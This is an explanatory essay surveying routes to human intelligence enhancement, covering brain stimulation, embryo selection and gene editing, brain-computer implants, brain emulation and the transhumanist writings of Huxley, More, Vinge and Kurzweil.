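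Early studies of electrical brain stimulation, many of them tiny, reported gains in memory, arithmetic and verbal fluency (the ability to list words quickly). In 2015, Jared Horvath and colleagues pooled single-session results in healthy people and found no significant effect in any of 59 analyses. Pooling can hide real effects if laboratories place the electrodes differently, but direct replications have failed too. In 2016, Tracy Vannorsdall and colleagues reported that they could not reproduce an earlier gain in verbal fluency.

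In a study of 133 healthy older adults published in 2021, Kristina Horne and colleagues found evidence against a benefit from combining repeated brain stimulation with training, an approach that had looked more promising. They had registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favorable results afterward.

Alternating current has produced a better result recently. In 2022 Shrey Grover and colleagues stimulated people aged 65 to 88 for 20 minutes a day on four consecutive days, and their recall of word lists improved for at least a month. This is encouraging for memory in older people, but recalling word lists is only one task, and the trial provides little evidence about healthy young adults.

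Stimulation may also improve one ability while impairing another. In 2013, Teresa Iuculano and Roi Cohen Kadosh taught volunteers a made-up set of number symbols. Stimulating one part of the brain helped the volunteers learn the symbols but made them use the symbols less automatically, and stimulating another part had the opposite effect. The usual physical side effects are mild, such as tingling and itching. A person experimenting at home would probably never notice a mental impairment like this.

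### Why evolution hasn't already done it

Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, suggest asking of any proposed enhancement, "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" Evolution has had a very long time to adjust the brain, and we barely understand the result. If a simple chemical change would make people smarter at no cost, it is odd that natural selection never found it. They accept three kinds of answer:

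1. The trade-offs have changed. The brain makes up 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, and about 60% in newborns. A hungrier brain was dangerous when food was scarce, but many people could now afford the calories. Caesarean sections have also relaxed the limit that the birth canal put on the size of a baby's head.
2. People want something different from what evolution selected for. Someone may want to be better at mathematics even if it never leads to more children.
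3. Evolution lacked the tools. It could not have built an implant out of metal and silicon, however useful one might have been.

A drug that slightly increased the brain's energy supply would pass this test. Modafinil, which reduces sleep, does less well. If sleep only saved energy, cheap food would make it reasonable to sleep less, but sleep has other functions that scientists poorly understand. Bostrom and Sandberg therefore expect a drug that cuts sleep to have more troublesome side effects than one that only burns calories. The test is better for choosing which enhancements to investigate than for deciding whether they work, because it is easy to invent a plausible story about our ancestors.

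The objection that evolution would already have made any beneficial change is weaker for embryo selection. Selection chooses among combinations of genes that two parents could have passed on anyway, without changing anyone's biology, and variants that improve IQ test scores may not have helped people leave more descendants.

### How embryo selection works

1. A clinic collects eggs, fertilizes them in the laboratory and grows the embryos for several days. A typical cycle of in vitro fertilization (IVF) yields about five usable embryos.
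2. Staff remove a few cells from each embryo, and a laboratory reads their DNA.
3. Software adds up the estimated effects of thousands of genetic variants to give each embryo a polygenic score.
4. The parents choose which embryo to transfer to the womb first.

If they pick the highest score for IQ, the expected gain over a random embryo is

gain = M × 15 × √V ÷ √2

M is how far above average the best of n random draws should be, in standard deviations, and equals 1.54 for ten embryos. V is the share of the variance in IQ that the score explains, so 15 × √V is the score's spread across the population in IQ points. Dividing by √2 adjusts this spread for siblings, who vary less because they have the same parents. With ten embryos and a score that explains 5% of the variance, the gain is 1.54 × 15 × √0.05 ÷ √2, or about 3.7 points.

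| Share of IQ variance explained | Best of 2 | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.3 points | 2.8 | 3.7 | 5.9 |
| 19% | 2.6 | 5.4 | 7.1 | 11.6 |
| 50% | 4.2 | 8.7 | 11.5 | 18.8 |

Going from ten embryos to 100 adds only about 60% to the gain, because record-breaking draws become rarer as the batch grows.

### What reduces the gain

Scores often predict less well within a family than across a population. Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* explains that genetically similar people also tend to share regions and social circumstances. A score can therefore pick up the effects of a wealthy neighborhood, which don't help in choosing between siblings because they grow up in the same one. According to Emily Merchant, quoted in UC Davis Letters and Science Magazine, a score that predicts years of education explains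 about 15% of the variance among unrelated white Americans but only about 5% among siblings. If an IQ score had the same weakness, the expected gain from choosing among ten embryos would be 3.7 points, rather than the 6.3 points implied by the 15% figure.

Merchant adds that the education score explains almost none of the variance among people of color. Researchers have trained most scores on people of European ancestry, and many variants in a score are only markers near the DNA that affects the trait. A marker that predicts a trait in one population may not predict it in another. Newer intelligence scores transfer better but still lose roughly a third of their effect among African Americans, which would cut a seven-point gain to less than five.

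The formula also holds only if the best embryo becomes a baby. Suppose a couple has five embryos, a score that explains 19% of the variance, and a 50% chance that each transfer leads to a birth, and they transfer the embryos one at a time from best to worst. If they have a child, their average gain is about 3 points instead of 5.4. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* modeled losses at every stage in two groups of real patients, using the weaker scores of 2016, and got average gains of 0.39 and 0.68 points.

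### The 2014 projections and the services on sale

Shulman and Bostrom's *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014) made the best-known projections of IQ gains from embryo selection. It estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos would add 11.5 points, a figure reproduced in Interweave Consulting's *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016). The estimate assumed that the predicted IQs of sibling embryos would have a standard deviation of 7.5 points, which would require a genetic score that explained half of all variance in IQ, and no such score existed. A 2019 study in *Cell* estimated the gain at about 2.5 points for five embryos and 3 for ten.

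The scores have improved quickly since then. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) reports that Nucleus Genomics, an American company, announced a new intelligence model in September 2026, which the company says explains about 19% of the variance between siblings. The 14 points Nucleus advertises is the gap between the best and worst of ten embryos. The gain over an average embryo is half that, about 7 points, which matches the formula's result. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* reports a similar claim from a rival, Herasight, of six to nine points depending on the number of embryos.

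The 19% is corrected for chance variation in the volunteers' results on a short test of verbal and numerical reasoning. If the test's reliability is about 0.6, the genetic score explains only about 11.5% of the variance in actual results, which corresponds to a gain of 5.5 points on that test from ten embryos. The correction is reasonable in principle, since parents care about ability rather than luck on one short test, but the 7-point figure depends on the correction being accurate.

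Further improvement will be harder. Nucleus says its score already captures about 62% of the effect of common variants on cognitive ability. Capturing all of it would raise the gain to about 9 points, the same ceiling that *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* calculated years earlier. A gain of 11.5 points would require using rarer variants too.

An average gain is also a poor guide to a single choice. If siblings' IQs have a correlation of 0.5, Nucleus's figures mean that the higher-scoring of two embryos would have the higher IQ about 64% of the time. Shortly before the launch, the advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying that it could accurately identify the smartest embryo. Nucleus said it would appeal. The watchdog's complaint can be valid even if the average gain is real, and the advertisements would be much fairer if they gave both the average gain and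 the 64% figure.

The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM), the main professional body for American fertility doctors, opposes the practice. ASRM (2025) concluded that polygenic screening is not ready for clinical use even for disease, and ASRM's *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2026) says that nobody should use it to select nonmedical traits. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening*, which examined breast cancer scores, notes that the long-term effects on children's health are unknown. Researchers have tested polygenic scores for intelligence on people already born, but no child selected as an embryo is yet old enough for an adult IQ test.

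Cost will keep the effect on society small for now. In *Emerging embryo-selection technologies are currently 'little more than snake oil'*, Martschenko and Trejo put one cycle of IVF at $15,000 to $20,000 in the United States, and most couples need three or four cycles. Scoring the embryos costs extra, up to $50,000 for 100 embryos at one company. They worry that rich families of European ancestry would get most of the benefit, adding a genetic advantage to the advantages they already have. That worry seems justified over several generations, but the near-term effect would be modest because IVF accounts for only about 2.5% of American births. If every one of those children gained five points, the average for their generation would rise by an eighth of a point. The children would also take about two decades to grow up, and many forecasters expect AGI by then.

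### Editing an embryo's genes

Instead of choosing among several embryos, scientists can edit the DNA of one. The usual tool, CRISPR, uses a guide molecule to bring an enzyme to a matching stretch of DNA. The enzyme cuts the DNA, and the sequence changes when the cell repairs the cut. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. The edits did not exactly match the natural variant he was trying to copy. A Chinese court later sent him to prison. His work showed that edited embryos can become living children, but nobody has shown that editing can raise a person's intelligence.

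Intelligence is a bad target for gene editing because so many variants affect it. Even the strongest common ones change IQ by only about half a point. Matching a seven-point gain from selection would therefore take at least 14 successful edits, in an embryo that started with the worse version of each variant. Researchers would also have to know which variants cause the difference. A marker is good enough for ranking embryos, but editing it does nothing if the real cause is a nearby variant.

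Each additional cut adds to the risk of damaging the DNA, and in some experiments embryos have lost whole chromosomes. This makes consent a harder problem for editing than for selection. A child born after selection would not have existed if the parents had picked a different embryo, whereas a botched edit injures a child who could have been born unedited, and who might also pass the damage on to their own children.

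### Lab-grown eggs and repeated selection

The number of eggs a woman can safely provide limits ordinary selection. If a laboratory could turn skin or blood cells into eggs, a couple might choose among hundreds of embryos. *How to Make Superbabies* estimates that going from ten embryos to 200 would raise the gain from about 6 points to 11.5.

Japanese researchers made working eggs from mouse skin cells in 2016, and some grew into fertile mice. Doing this with human cells is proving much harder. In 2025 a team in Oregon put the nuclei of skin cells into donated human eggs and fertilized the results. Only about 9% developed for six days, and their chromosomes were abnormal. The method uses up a donated egg for every new one, so it would not provide hundreds of eggs. City News Service's *Super babies?* reports that Conception, a startup backed by Sam Altman, is trying to make eggs from blood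 cells, and describes such work as early-stage research.

Lab-grown eggs and sperm would also allow iterated embryo selection, which Carl Shulman described in 2009:

1. Score a batch of embryos and keep the best ones.
2. Take stem cells from these embryos and turn them into eggs and sperm.
3. Combine the eggs and sperm to make a new batch.
4. Repeat this as often as needed, then transfer an embryo from the last batch to a womb.

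Shulman and Bostrom imagined eggs and sperm maturing within six months, so five generations might take under three years instead of more than a century. If selection added seven IQ points per generation, five generations would add 35, but the gain would probably shrink each time because selection uses up the genetic differences it depends on. The embryos would also become less closely related to the people who wanted a child, and laboratories would need many donors to avoid inbreeding.

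MIRI's *New Paper* (2013) reprints the summary of an early version of Shulman and Bostrom's paper. They expected ordinary selection to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years, and very large ones only with lab-grown eggs and sperm. That forecast still looks right. *Iterated embryo selection* says the main obstacle is making eggs and sperm from embryonic stem cells, and *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* says the whole process may not be feasible for decades.

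Bostrom and Sandberg's question also becomes harder to answer with each round of selection. Ordinary selection produces a child within the normal range for a family, but many rounds could produce combinations of genes that no living person has ever had. Scores based on existing people might not predict well for such combinations, or further gains might bring health problems that are rare at ordinary levels. Finding out would require raising the first children, who could not have consented.

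## Computer aids, brain implants and brain emulation

Computers can help people think without genetic changes or a wait for children to grow up. The simplest aids stay outside the head, implants connect a computer to the brain, and brain emulation would replace the brain with a computer.

### Engelbart and the extended mind

In 1962 Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, published a plan for "augmenting human intellect". He argued that what people can do mentally depends on their tools, the language they use to describe problems, their methods and their training, as well as their brains. A small change in one of these can alter much larger tasks. He imagined a writing machine that let an author assemble a new draft from pieces of old ones. An author who can try five arrangements of an argument in an afternoon will probably end up with a better argument. To show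 how a worse tool hinders work, Engelbart tied a brick to a pencil and measured how much it slowed his writing.

In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated a mouse, linked documents and shared editing on a screen. Engelbart wanted the team to use its own tools to build better tools, a human version of recursive self-improvement.

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers went further in their 1998 paper *The Extended Mind*. In their example, Inga wants to see an exhibition, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in the notebook he always carries for important information, and goes too. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so he, like her, believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, and the notebook is part of his mind.

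Clark and Chalmers don't count every tool as part of the mind. Otto's notebook qualifies because he always has it with him, finds things in it easily, trusts it automatically, and wrote down only what he had already accepted. A chatbot on a phone is always available and easy to use, but most of its answers are new to the person asking, so it is more like a colleague than a memory. Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa reject the argument because a tool can affect thinking without being part of it. Either way, Otto does well with the notebook and badly without it, and researchers can test whether the same is true of people who use AI.

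### People working with AI

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Results were worse for making decisions than for creating content. Combining the two tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task and to hurt when the AI was better.

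Suppose an AI diagnoses 90 of 100 cases correctly. A doctor reviews its answers and corrects four of the ten mistakes, but changes eight right answers to wrong ones, so together they get 86 right. If a newer AI gets 98 right and the doctor corrects one of its two mistakes, she makes the result worse if she wrongly overrules more than one of the 98 correct answers. As AI improves, people have to become much more selective about when to overrule it.

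People can also fail to get good answers out of a capable system. In a randomized trial first released in 2025, Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical problems. Language models alone identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people without them. Users often left out important details and didn't always pick the right one of the model's suggestions.

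AI was more useful in a 2025 trial by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble developed product ideas. One person with AI did about as well as two people without it.

The models in all these trials are now old, and stronger ones probably make it harder for a person to add anything. But people still can. When Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, Claude supplied the crucial steps, but Alpöge chose the earlier proof they started from.

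How well people perform after losing access to AI depends on how they used it. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 as a mathematics practice aid with nearly a thousand Turkish high school students. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without it. Students whose version gave hints written by teachers did 127% better in practice and about as well on the exam as students who had practiced without AI.

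Adults show similar effects. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic (2026) asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with AI weren't significantly faster, and they scored 50% on a quiz afterward, compared with 67% for the others. In Poland, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors who had started using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without AI, they found at least one precancerous growth in 22.4% of patients, down from 28.4% before they started using it. This wasn't a randomized trial, so a change in patients or workload might explain part of the drop.

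Losing a skill to a reliable tool can be harmless. Few people regret that they can't work out square roots by hand. But the doctor in the earlier example needs her own skill to catch the AI's mistakes.

### From neurons to text

Most current brain implants read from the motor cortex, which controls movement, in people whose signals no longer reach their muscles. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) describes a typing implant from BrainGate, a group of academic researchers who have tested such devices since 2004:

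1. The person looks at a keyboard on a screen. Each key corresponds to moving one finger up, moving it down or curling it, which gives 30 movements for ten fingers. The person tries to make the movement for the letter they want.
2. Neurons in the motor cortex fire even if the finger doesn't move. Each firing is an electrical pulse that lasts about a thousandth of a second, and nearby electrodes pick it up.
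3. A decoder estimates which movement the person intended. It has learned from signals recorded while the person tried to type known sentences, and as few as 30 sentences are enough.
4. A language model corrects unlikely results. If the signals fit "the" and "thr" about equally well, it chooses "the".

One participant, who has a spinal cord injury, typed 22 words a minute with 1.6% of them wrong. That is 110 characters a minute, compared with 90 for BrainGate's earlier implant that decoded attempted handwriting, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*. The other participant, who has ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells that control muscles, typed more slowly.

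Decoding attempted speech can be faster. In 2023 Sean Metzger and colleagues in San Francisco reached 78 words a minute with 253 electrodes on the surface of the brain, but about a quarter of the words were wrong. In 2024 Nicholas Card and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, placed 256 electrodes in the cortex of a man with ALS. He spoke at about 32 words a minute, and the system decoded 97.5% of the words correctly.

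The implant made by Neuralink, Elon Musk's company, has 1,024 electrodes spread over 64 flexible threads that a robot inserts, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025). The stiff Utah arrays common in academic trials typically have 96 electrodes each. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which compiles the company's own announcements, reports that some participants have typed up to 40 words a minute by linking ten letters to ten imagined fingers.

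More electrodes help only if they stay in place. After some threads pulled out of the first Neuralink patient's brain, 10 to 15% of his electrodes still worked, and 39% of the second patient's worked, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. Neuralink says it has since made changes, that the signal improved in 18 of the next 20 participants, and that the device has caused no serious harm.

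Neuralink had 21 participants in January 2026 and more than 30 by November, when American regulators allowed it to start a pivotal trial in people with ALS. Such a trial is meant to provide the main evidence for an application to sell a device. Silverman notes in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the implant remains experimental and that Neuralink didn't say how many people would take part. Another Neuralink trial has turned a patient's imagined speech into audible words in the patient's own voice from before the illness, but Myle notes in *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words* that peer-reviewed data are still pending.

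### Restoring an ability or exceeding it

These implants restore abilities lost to illness or injury. Twenty-two words a minute is a big improvement for someone who would otherwise spell with eye movements, but it is slow for someone who can use their hands.

Cursor control comes closest to normal ability. Researchers measure it in bits per second, where one bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, and people score higher by selecting small targets quickly and accurately. An able-bodied person with a mouse manages 8 to 10 bits per second, and a Neuralink participant named Nick passed 10 in his first week, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). A healthy person would be accepting the risks of brain surgery for cursor control that a mouse already provides.

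Improving memory or reasoning would be a better reason for implant surgery. In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues worked with epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus, which is important for memory. They recorded activity there while each patient successfully memorized something, then stimulated the hippocampus with a similar pattern. Performance on a picture-memory task improved by about 35%. But epilepsy often damages memory, so we can't tell from this experiment whether a healthy person would benefit.

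Newer companies want to avoid putting wires in the brain. Merge Labs, which Sam Altman co-founded, raised $252 million in January 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs* says the company plans to use ultrasound to interact with more neurons less invasively, but describes only goals, with no results in people. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘The pieces are finally in place’* that Bridge Neurotech raised $13.5 million in October to read the brain by ultrasound without surgery. Ultrasound can cover a lot of the brain, but it usually detects changes in blood flow, which lag behind the neurons by a second or more. That delay is a serious problem for anything as fast as typing.

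Neuralink has patented a different approach, described in Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026). Surgeons would lay lab-grown neurons on the brain's surface, where they would grow into the cortex. Electrodes or a camera would read these neurons, and light would send signals to them. Threads push brain tissue aside, which this method is meant to avoid, but the patent is not evidence that it works.

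### The brain's ten bits a second

Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of Caltech argue in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025) that a better interface wouldn't make people much faster, because human thought and action run at only about 10 bits a second. For a fast typist, the calculation is

120 words a minute × 5 characters × 1 bit per character ÷ 60 seconds = 10 bits per second

A character of English carries only about one bit because readers can often guess the next one. Zheng and Meister get similar results for tasks that don't depend on fast fingers. A champion at solving Rubik's cubes blindfolded needs about 5.5 seconds to memorize one of 4.3 × 10^19 arrangements, which is 65 bits, or 12 bits a second. The eyes, by contrast, take in about a billion bits a second. Zheng and Meister conclude that Musk could just as well use a telephone instead of a brain implant.

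The table applies their figure of one bit per character to the implants and ignores errors.

| Output | Words per minute | Words wrong | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrainGate, attempted finger movements | 22 | 1.6% | 1.8 |
| UC Davis, attempted speech | 32 | 2.5% | 2.7 |
| Neuralink, imagined fingers | Up to 40 | Not given | 3.3 |
| San Francisco, attempted speech | 78 | About 25% | 6.5 |
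| Fast typist | 120 | | 10 |
| Neuralink's target for speech | 140 | | 11.7 |

The implants can still improve before they reach the limit Zheng and Meister describe, but even Neuralink's target for speech would be only slightly faster than fast typing.

Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski replied in 2025 that the brain as a whole works much faster than 10 bits a second. That figure counts only deliberate choices and leaves out the constant adjustments that keep a person upright or stop a glass from slipping. They are right about the brain, but sending those adjustments to a computer wouldn't help anyone write or reason faster.

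Electrodes can carry more information. Paradromics' *Clinical Study* reports more than 200 bits a second with a delay of 56 milliseconds for the company's implant, but the information came from sounds that researchers played to sheep, not from anything the sheep were trying to express. Musk expects implants to beat existing records by orders of magnitude, which would require a useful source of information in the brain other than deliberate choices. Mental images that people can't easily put into words might be one such source. An implant might also avoid the output limit by writing knowledge directly into memory, but nobody has shown how to do this, and it would require knowing how a particular brain stores facts.

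Ten bits are enough to choose one of 1,024 options, and an AI agent can turn a one-sentence request into a day's work. For a healthy person, a better AI therefore looks much more valuable than a faster connection to it.

### How to emulate a brain

An emulation has to do more than behave like its original. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer well, but if someone asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. They call this a simulation. An emulation reproduces the causes inside the brain at some chosen level of detail, so it would either have the memory or report that it didn't. Making one takes four steps:

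1. Scanning. Technicians preserve a dead brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometers thick, and photograph each slice with an electron microscope.
2. Tracing. Software follows every neuron from slice to slice and marks the synapses, where neurons pass signals to one another. People then correct places where it has split one neuron in two or merged two into one. The finished wiring diagram is a connectome.
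3. Inferring how each cell behaves. Researchers have to work out what makes each neuron fire, how strongly each synapse acts, and how experience changes it.
4. Simulation. A computer calculates the activity of all the neurons from moment to moment. It also needs a real or simulated body, so that the brain can sense and act.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped by autumn 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | About ten complete maps |
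| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain scanned, corrections under way |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete maps of the adult brain |
| Mouse | 70 million | A cubic millimeter, about 0.2% of the brain |
| Human | 86 billion | A cubic millimeter, less than 0.0001% of the brain |

Scientists have accurately traced only a small part of the mouse and human samples. By the time of the report, they had checked 104 of about 16,000 cells in the human sample.

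### What wiring predicts

A connectome can show that neuron A has ten synapses onto neuron B without showing whether they excite B, making it more likely to fire, or inhibit it, making it less likely. Scientists can often guess which from A's shape or the chemicals it uses, but the strength of the synapses is harder to determine.

Wiring alone is probably not enough to emulate the worm, since its first connectome dates from 1986 and nobody has done it yet. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues activated individual neurons in the worm's head with light and measured the response in others, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often traveled differently than expected from the wiring, partly because neurons also release chemicals called neuropeptides, which can act on cells the neurons don't touch. The worm has more than 300 of them. The best models Zanichelli and colleagues describe can crawl in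 a realistic zigzag and respond to simple sensations, but none reproduces everything a worm does, including learning.

The fly's wiring has been surprisingly informative. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) built a model of more than 127,000 neurons and 50 million synapses from the fly's connectome and predictions of which chemical each neuron uses to signal. They adjusted only one number, the strength of all synapses, until stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons produced the right activity in a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts. The model was then correct on 91% of 164 predictions about feeding and grooming, including predictions of what happens when researchers switch particular neurons on or off.

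Feeding and grooming are fairly simple responses, though, in which signals run from the senses toward the muscles. Every neuron in the model is silent until someone stimulates it, and the model leaves out most of the chemistry behind states such as hunger. It can predict which neurons help a fly extend its mouthparts when it tastes sugar, but not whether a well-fed fly will look for a mate instead of eating.

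Janne Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) found a way to estimate some of the missing values. They built a network with the wiring of the fly's visual system and trained it to detect motion in film clips. Many of its simulated neurons came to respond like the real ones. The network did much worse when the researchers gave it the wrong wiring or mixed up excitation and inhibition. The method depends on knowing what a circuit is for, which is easier with a motion-detection circuit than with most circuits in the human brain.

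Eric Wang and colleagues (2025) accurately predicted how tens of thousands of neurons in the mouse visual cortex would respond to new videos, using recordings of the neurons' activity but no data on their wiring. Yazan Billeh and colleagues (2020) instead built a detailed model of a small column of mouse visual cortex and adjusted it until the neurons fired at realistic rates. Researchers later found that the model's pattern of electrical currents was still wrong, and corrected this by changing connection strengths and adding feedback from elsewhere in the brain. Many combinations of settings can produce the same firing rates, so matching one measurement doesn't prove that a model works as the brain does.

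### Which step limits progress

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2008 that simulating a human brain in real time would take about 10^18 operations a second if a model of simple firing neurons were detailed enough. Modeling the electrical activity within each neuron would take 10^22, and modeling individual molecules 10^43. The 2025 report puts a mouse brain at about 10^14 operations a second. Scaling that up by the number of neurons gives roughly 10^17 for a human, and the report says that detailed real-time human models would need exascale computers, which do at least 10^18. Both figures are close to Sandberg and Bostrom's lowest estimate and far below the others, but nobody yet knows how much detail an emulation needs.

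If the low figures are right, moving data between chips is a bigger obstacle than computing power. Training Grok 4 would have averaged about 3 × 10^19 operations a second even if it had taken half a year. In 2024 Wenlian Lu and colleagues simulated 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 graphics chips, and the simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain. They estimated the connections from brain scans too coarse to show single neurons, so the network was the size of a human brain but not a copy of any particular person's.

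Scanning and tracing are expensive but improving. Imaging a whole human brain within ten years would take around 30,000 electron microscopes. At 10-nanometer resolution the images would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, more than a tenth of the world's estimated digital storage in 2025, though compression could greatly reduce that. In 2018 tracing a fly neuron by hand took about 11 hours. In the project that finished the fly connectome, software did the tracing and people spent about 19 minutes per neuron correcting it. Correcting the tracing of a whole mouse brain could still cost more than $1 billion, but a newer AI system reportedly makes that work 84 times as fast.

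The third step, inferring how each cell behaves, is the hardest because no one has a reliable way to do it. Researchers could fit a model to recordings of a living brain, but no one has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once while capturing every firing. The record in mice is about a million neurons, roughly 1% of the total, and that recording was far too slow to capture individual firings. Light scatters too much in brain tissue to reach the deeper neurons, and Zanichelli and colleagues think complete recordings of a human brain may never be possible.

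They propose learning how structure relates to behavior in worms, fish and flies, where scientists can measure nearly everything, and then applying what they learn to larger brains. That seems sensible, though a rule that works for flies might fail for human neurons. The report estimates that fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation. Unless AI takes over much of the research, human brain emulation seems likely to arrive considerably later than most forecasters expect AGI.

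### A machine intelligence and perhaps a person

An accurate emulation of an adult's brain would be a machine with a human's general abilities, and its makers could build it without understanding how intelligence works. They could also copy it or run it faster than a human brain. Whether it counted as AGI would depend on the definition. One emulated bookkeeper would fail LEAP's test, which covers every desk job, but a collection of emulated experts from every occupation might pass if they ran fast and cheaply enough.

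The emulation might also be the person whose brain was scanned. Philosophers who follow John Locke think a person continues as long as their memories and character do, and an emulation would have both. Others, such as Eric Olson, think a person is a living animal. On that view, the person died, and the emulation is a new being with that person's memories.

Copying is a problem for the first view. If a company ran two emulations of Otto, both would remember his notebook and claim to be him. They can't both be the same person as Otto, because they are not the same person as each other. Derek Parfit responded to such cases by arguing that strict identity isn't what people should care about. On Parfit's view, if Otto's memories and plans continue in both copies, he has most of what matters in survival, even though neither is strictly him.

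None of this would comfort Otto if the emulation had no experiences. John Searle argued that simulating a mind doesn't produce one, just as simulating a storm doesn't make anyone wet. Functionalists, who think that what makes something a mind is what its parts do rather than what they are made of, reply that thinking is more like arithmetic, which a simulated calculator really does perform. Asking the emulation wouldn't settle the argument, since an accurate copy of Otto's brain would say it was conscious whether or not it was.

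## Human enhancement and machine intelligence in transhumanist thought

Transhumanists think people may and should use technology to exceed present human biological limits. Since at least the 1990s, they have treated smarter machines and smarter people as parts of one project, though the word "transhumanism" is older than that connection. An emulated brain, for example, would be a capable machine and perhaps also an enhanced person.

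### From Huxley to the Extropians

In *Transhumanism* (1957), the biologist Julian Huxley compared humanity to someone suddenly appointed managing director of evolution without being asked. He thought most people developed only a small part of their mental and spiritual abilities, and he wanted science to find out how to develop the rest. He proposed the word "transhumanism" for "man remaining man, but transcending himself". His methods were education, better surroundings and spiritual training. He didn't mention thinking machines, although the program Logic Theorist had been proving theorems the year before.

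The philosopher Max More gave the word "transhumanism" a more radical meaning in 1990. In *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, he recalls that his movement learned of Huxley's essay only years later. More wanted intelligent life to evolve "beyond its currently human form" through science and technology, and he lists AI among the relevant fields, along with genetic engineering and brain-computer interfaces. He says most transhumanists think a mind needs some physical form but not necessarily a biological one. For someone who believes that, improving a brain and building a machine are both ways to take intelligent life beyond its human form.

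More's group called themselves Extropians. *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998) defined extropy as the extent of a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality and capacity for improvement, a definition that could apply to a person or a computer. Ben Goertzel's *The Extropian Creed* names Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky among the well-known people associated with the movement.

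### Vinge's four routes

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, put machines and enhancement on one list. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction novelist, described four ways to create superhuman intelligence:

1. Computers become superhumanly intelligent.
2. Large computer networks, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman intelligence.
3. The connection between a person and a computer becomes so close that the person counts as superhuman.
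4. Biologists improve the human brain.

Vernor Vinge called the result of creating superhuman intelligence the Singularity because our models of the future would stop working beyond that point. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence would probably be much easier than building AI, because human evolution had already solved the hardest problems. That looks wrong so far. He wrote that a brain implant transmitting even 100 bits a second would greatly help stroke patients, but by the measure used earlier, the typing and speech implants tested since then transmit fewer than seven.

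He had also hoped that amplification would be safer, but ended up unsure. Enhancing a few individuals could create a "sinister elite", and a mind built from scratch might be more benign than a human one, which carries a long evolutionary history of deadly competition.

Vinge also distinguished a faster mind from a qualitatively better one. A dog's mind running at enormous speed might never have a human insight. By the same reasoning, a sped-up emulation of an ordinary person could do years of work in a week while understanding only what that person could eventually have understood.

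### Kurzweil's 2029 and 2045

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that progress keeps speeding up because each generation of technology helps people build the next, and success attracts more money. When one method, such as shrinking transistors, reaches its limits, he argued, another replaces it. He estimated that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade. At exactly that pace, a century of progress at the 2001 rate would take about 30 years. Kurzweil gave 25, presumably because he expected the doublings themselves to come faster. These figures are hard to test because there is no agreed unit for overall progress, though computing power per dollar is easier to measure.

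His 1999 forecast for 2029 went beyond typed conversation. According to TIME, he expected computers to match human intelligence in every domain by then. His date for the Singularity is 2045. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the calculation from his 2005 book:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy 10^17 calculations a second.
2. The world will spend about $1 trillion a year on computing, so each year's new machines will provide at least 10^26 calculations a second. That is Kurzweil's estimate for all human brains together.
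3. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10^26, and a year's new machines will be a billion times as powerful as all human brains.
4. Kurzweil considers this a large enough change to call the Singularity.

AI Impacts objects that he gives no clear reason for choosing a billion times human capacity rather than, say, equality. It also points out that the argument doesn't show that software will keep up.

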